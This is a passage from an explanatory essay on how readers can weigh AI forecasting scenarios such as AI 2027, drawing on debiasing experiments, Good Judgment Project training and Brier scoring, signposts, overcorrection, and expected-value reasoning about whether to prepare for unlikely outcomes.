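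The alternative doesn't have to be the exact opposite. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) gave 307 students information about two fire fighters, one successful and one not. Both fire fighters had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the material showed no link between taking risks and doing the job well. Some students then explained why such a link might exist, some explained two different possibilities, and a control group did arithmetic. Everyone then rated the link from 1 (risk-takers do much worse) to 13 (they do much better), with 7 meaning no link.

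| What the students explained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 |
| Why risk-takers do worse | 5.9 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 10.1 |
| Two different possibilities | 8.2 to 8.9 |

Explaining one possibility pushed the ratings a long way towards it, and explaining a second removed the effect. This happened whether the second explanation reversed the first or gave a reason why risk-taking might not matter.

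In a second study, 548 students read about an upcoming game between two school football teams. Those who explained a convincing win by one team came to favour that team. Those who explained both a convincing win and a close win by the same team did not, although they still tended to remember facts in its favour. Hirt and Markman concluded that explaining a second outcome prompts people to consider further possibilities on their own. In a third study, the technique's effect depended on how plausible people found the alternative. So a reader of *AI 2027* could explain how the same events might take until 2035, which is probably more useful than explaining an outcome they find implausible, such as everyone abandoning computers.

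In these experiments, the second explanation only brought students back to the control group's opinion, which was also wrong, because the control group saw a link that the material didn't support. Returning to where they would have been was still the right result for the students, because they had learned nothing from explaining the first possibility. But a reader of a scenario may have learned something. In the invented example, going all the way back to 15 percent would discard two facts and a good argument.

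The technique has also had weaker effects in some later tests. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number already seen. Participants who had seen a supplier's high past score put their chance of using that supplier again at 74 percent on average, compared with 68 percent among those who had also considered the opposite. This difference is small, about 0.3 standard deviations, and the two groups' ratings of the supplier's service hardly differed.

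Two or three good reasons for an alternative are enough. In experiments on beliefs that outlive their evidence, people who listed many reasons for an alternative held on to the original belief more firmly than people who listed only a few, probably because the effort of finding so many made the alternative seem far-fetched. Writing the reasons down probably helps. In *Reasons for Confidence*, a 1980 study by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people wrote out arguments for and against each possible answer to a general knowledge question and rated how strong each argument was. Hirt and Markman count the study among the successful attempts to reduce overconfidence.

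Other people's counterarguments may work better than one's own. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compared several ways of helping people drop a belief after learning that the study behind it was invented. In one, people wrote at least three arguments for the opposite view, and in another they read three that the researchers supplied. A follow-up, *Enhancing misinformation correction*, found that supplying the arguments or teaching people about the bias worked better than an older method in which people explain every possible outcome before they read anything. Teaching people about this bias helped, whereas the warnings about hindsight failed, so a remedy that works for one bias may not work for another. If a good critic has answered a scenario, reading the critic is probably more useful than spending half an hour inventing objections.

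### What 45 minutes of training achieved

The best evidence that ordinary people can learn to make better forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers who entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. At the start of the first year, the researchers randomly assigned them to receive no training, probability training, or scenario training. The probability training took about 45 minutes and covered reference classes, averaging several estimates, and common errors. The scenario training was the same length and taught people to imagine more futures and to keep the probabilities of exclusive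 outcomes from adding up to more than 100 percent.

The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which measures how far a probability was from what happened. It adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90 percent chance, and so gives a 10 percent chance that it won't happen. If it happens, her score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

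and if it doesn't, her score is

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Always saying 50 percent gives 0.5 on every yes-or-no question. Some websites use only one of the two squared errors, which halves the scores, so it's important to check which version a site uses before comparing scores.

The following scores are for forecasters who worked alone in the first year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

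| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of 53 percent, and 0.40 corresponds to 55 percent. Training had a small benefit that lasted for months. Waiting helped much more, since even untrained forecasters improved from 0.44 to 0.31 as events drew nearer. The superforecasters, whom the researchers picked from the top 2 percent of the first year and grouped into teams, scored 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last.

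Over the tournament's four years, people who had training and worked alone scored between 6 and 12 percent better than those without training. Mellers and colleagues found that probability training worked better than scenario training in the first year, but the project's later analysis, which included only individuals who had attempted more than 30 questions, found no difference between the two.

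It is also unclear which part of the training helped, because people received all the parts together. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes (the project's term for reference classes) tended to be more accurate than others. This is a correlation, but it supports looking up a base rate before reading a scenario. The participants also weren't typical readers. All had a university degree, 83 percent were men, and they had volunteered to spend months forecasting world politics.

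Returning to a question also seems to help. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, report that among 743 participants, those who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, though careful people may simply update more. Forecasters in the tournament also usually had fresh news to respond to, whereas a reader who repeats her estimate after a week may have none, so the evidence is better for returning to the log every few months than for the one-week check.

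Some evidence suggests that training to reduce bias carries over to other tasks. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that business students who had played a training game about bias made better decisions on a later business case, apparently because they looked less for evidence that confirmed their first idea. The game gave players personal feedback and a lot of practice. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, are more cautious about how far such training carries over. They also point to weather forecasters, who become good at estimating the chance of rain partly because they soon find out whether it rained.

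### Why the log is hard to score

Someone who forecasts AI has to wait much longer to learn whether they were right. Questions in the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, while a question asked at the end of 2026 about the end of 2030 stays open for 1,461 days. In another tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, most questions still had no answer by 2025.

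A few early results don't reveal much either. Suppose five unrelated events each have a 20 percent chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 20 percent for each, and another says 5 percent. There is a 33 percent chance that none of the five happens, in which case the overconfident forecaster scores 0.005 and the better one scores 0.08, where lower is better. Even with 50 such questions, the overconfident forecaster would get the better score about one time in ten.

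The reader can still learn something before 2030 by adding signposts, which are nearer events that would change her estimate. For example, she might give a 35 percent chance that a large employer will publicly replace most of its remote staff with AI agents by the end of 2027. If that happens, she would raise her estimate for 2030 to 40 percent, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 20. Weighted by their chances, these two figures must average to her present estimate of 27 percent, and they do, because 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 20 = 27. If she planned to go up to 40 percent in one case and stay at 27 in the other, her present estimate would be too low.

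She can score the signpost itself at the end of 2027. A good score would show that she judges the near future well, though not that her long-range forecasts are right. The Brier score gives her no reason to exaggerate. If she believes something is 35 percent likely, writing 35 gives her an expected score of 0.455, which is better than the 0.5 she would expect from writing either 20 or 50.

### Discounting too much

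A reader who knows that the published set is skewed may correct too far, as happens in simpler settings. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) gave people a task that brought certain character traits to mind, then had them judge something in a seemingly unrelated study. People tended to judge in line with those traits, but when reminded of the first task, they judged in the opposite direction, presumably because they overcorrected for its influence. Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, studied corrections for the opposite kind of influence, which pushes judgments away from what people have in mind. Those corrections can overshoot too, so a reader who decides that sceptics have made her too complacent could also correct too far.

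In the invented example, suppose the reader remembers that fast scenarios are overrepresented and cuts her estimate from 35 percent to 5, which is below the 15 percent she started with. To justify dropping from 15 percent to 5, she would need evidence about 3.4 times as likely if AI won't do most remote work by 2030 as if it will. The existence of another exciting story is close to no evidence at all, so removing its influence should take her back to 27 percent, the figure the facts and arguments justify.

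A reader's estimate can reasonably be lower after reading a scenario than it was before. If many people recommended the scenario as the strongest argument for rapid change, and its central argument was weaker than she expected, she has a reason to lower her estimate. She can list that reason as evidence in her log, but "there are too many stories like this" doesn't belong there.

Discounting everything can also make a reader slow to notice real changes. Someone who had dismissed *AI 2027* because it resembled other stories might have dismissed METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 for the same reason. The report may have faults, but the number of stories about fast AI is not a reason to dismiss it.

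### Following an author's dates

You can just as easily let a scenario's author update your beliefs for you. W. F. Twyman Jr. gives an unusually frank account of this in *The Good News*. *AI 2027* left him "stunned into existential dread". He later noticed that its authors had moved their forecast to after 2030, took this as quiet backpedalling, and decided that he need not be so anxious about the next eighteen months. When he read *AI 2040* some months later, he concluded that the great moment had moved from 2027 to 2040, "a grand total change of thirteen years".

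But *AI 2040* describes a plan, and ten of Twyman's thirteen years come from the delay caused by its imaginary treaty. By the time the plan came out in July 2026, the team had moved its forecasts for automated coding earlier. Twyman understood that the happy future depends on leaders choosing wisely, and he had sensibly come to see *AI 2027* as one possible timeline among many. He still read 2040 as a forecast, and his mood changed with it.

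Readers can catch this mistake more easily if their log has a separate line for the author's view. On that line they record the author's date, the milestone it refers to, whether it is a mode or a median, and whether it comes from a forecast or a plan. When the author announces a new date, they can check whether it is comparable to the old one.

If it does, she should still move less than the author. Suppose she gives the team's view one-fifth of the weight in her estimate. If the team's probability for an event falls from 60 to 40 percent, hers should fall by one-fifth of 20 points, or four. If the team changed its mind because of a measurement already in her log, she shouldn't move at all.

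Famous dates can also act as anchors. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a number they had been given made estimates further from it. A reader can do the same with "2027" by writing down two reasons it could be too early and two it could be too late.

### Preparing for something unlikely

A reader can think a scenario will probably not happen and still have good reason to prepare for it. The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. Preparing is worthwhile, on average, if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents:

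cost of preparing < probability × loss avoided if it happens

Suppose the reader in the example works from home as a bookkeeper. If AI does most remote work by 2030, she expects to lose $80,000 in income before she finds a new career. An evening course would cost her $3,000 and reduce that loss by $30,000. Leaving her job now to retrain full-time would cost $18,000 and prevent the whole loss. These figures are also invented.

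| Choice | Average gain at 5% | At 20% | At 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening course | −$1,500 | $3,000 | $7,500 |
| Leave the job and retrain | −$14,000 | −$2,000 | $10,000 |

The course pays for itself on average at any probability above 10 percent, so she should take it even though she thinks the event is unlikely. She can decide this without settling whether the probability is 20 or 35 percent. Leaving her job is better only above 30 percent, so if she is considering that, she needs to know where the extra 15 points came from before she resigns. A reader with limited time can work out the probability at which her decision would change, and examine her estimate closely only if it is near that figure.

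A small probability matters more when the loss is large. A 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 billion, so a government could reasonably spend up to $5 billion to halve the chance. Many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster they couldn't recover from.

The method becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous, because the answer then depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can estimate well. Answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's extinction question differed 750,000-fold between two wordings, and the expected loss would differ by the same factor. It is also impossible to prepare for every unlikely disaster. Measures that would help in several branches are a safer choice. Savings would help the accountant if she lost her job to AI or a recession, or if she fell ill.

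Believing a scenario doesn't always justify preparing for it. If a reader is 90 percent sure of some change but nothing she can do would reduce the loss, spending money to prepare is a waste. She should record her decision about whether to prepare on its own line in the log, next to the probability at which she would reverse it. Otherwise, a year later, she may take having paid for a course as a sign that she had expected to need it.
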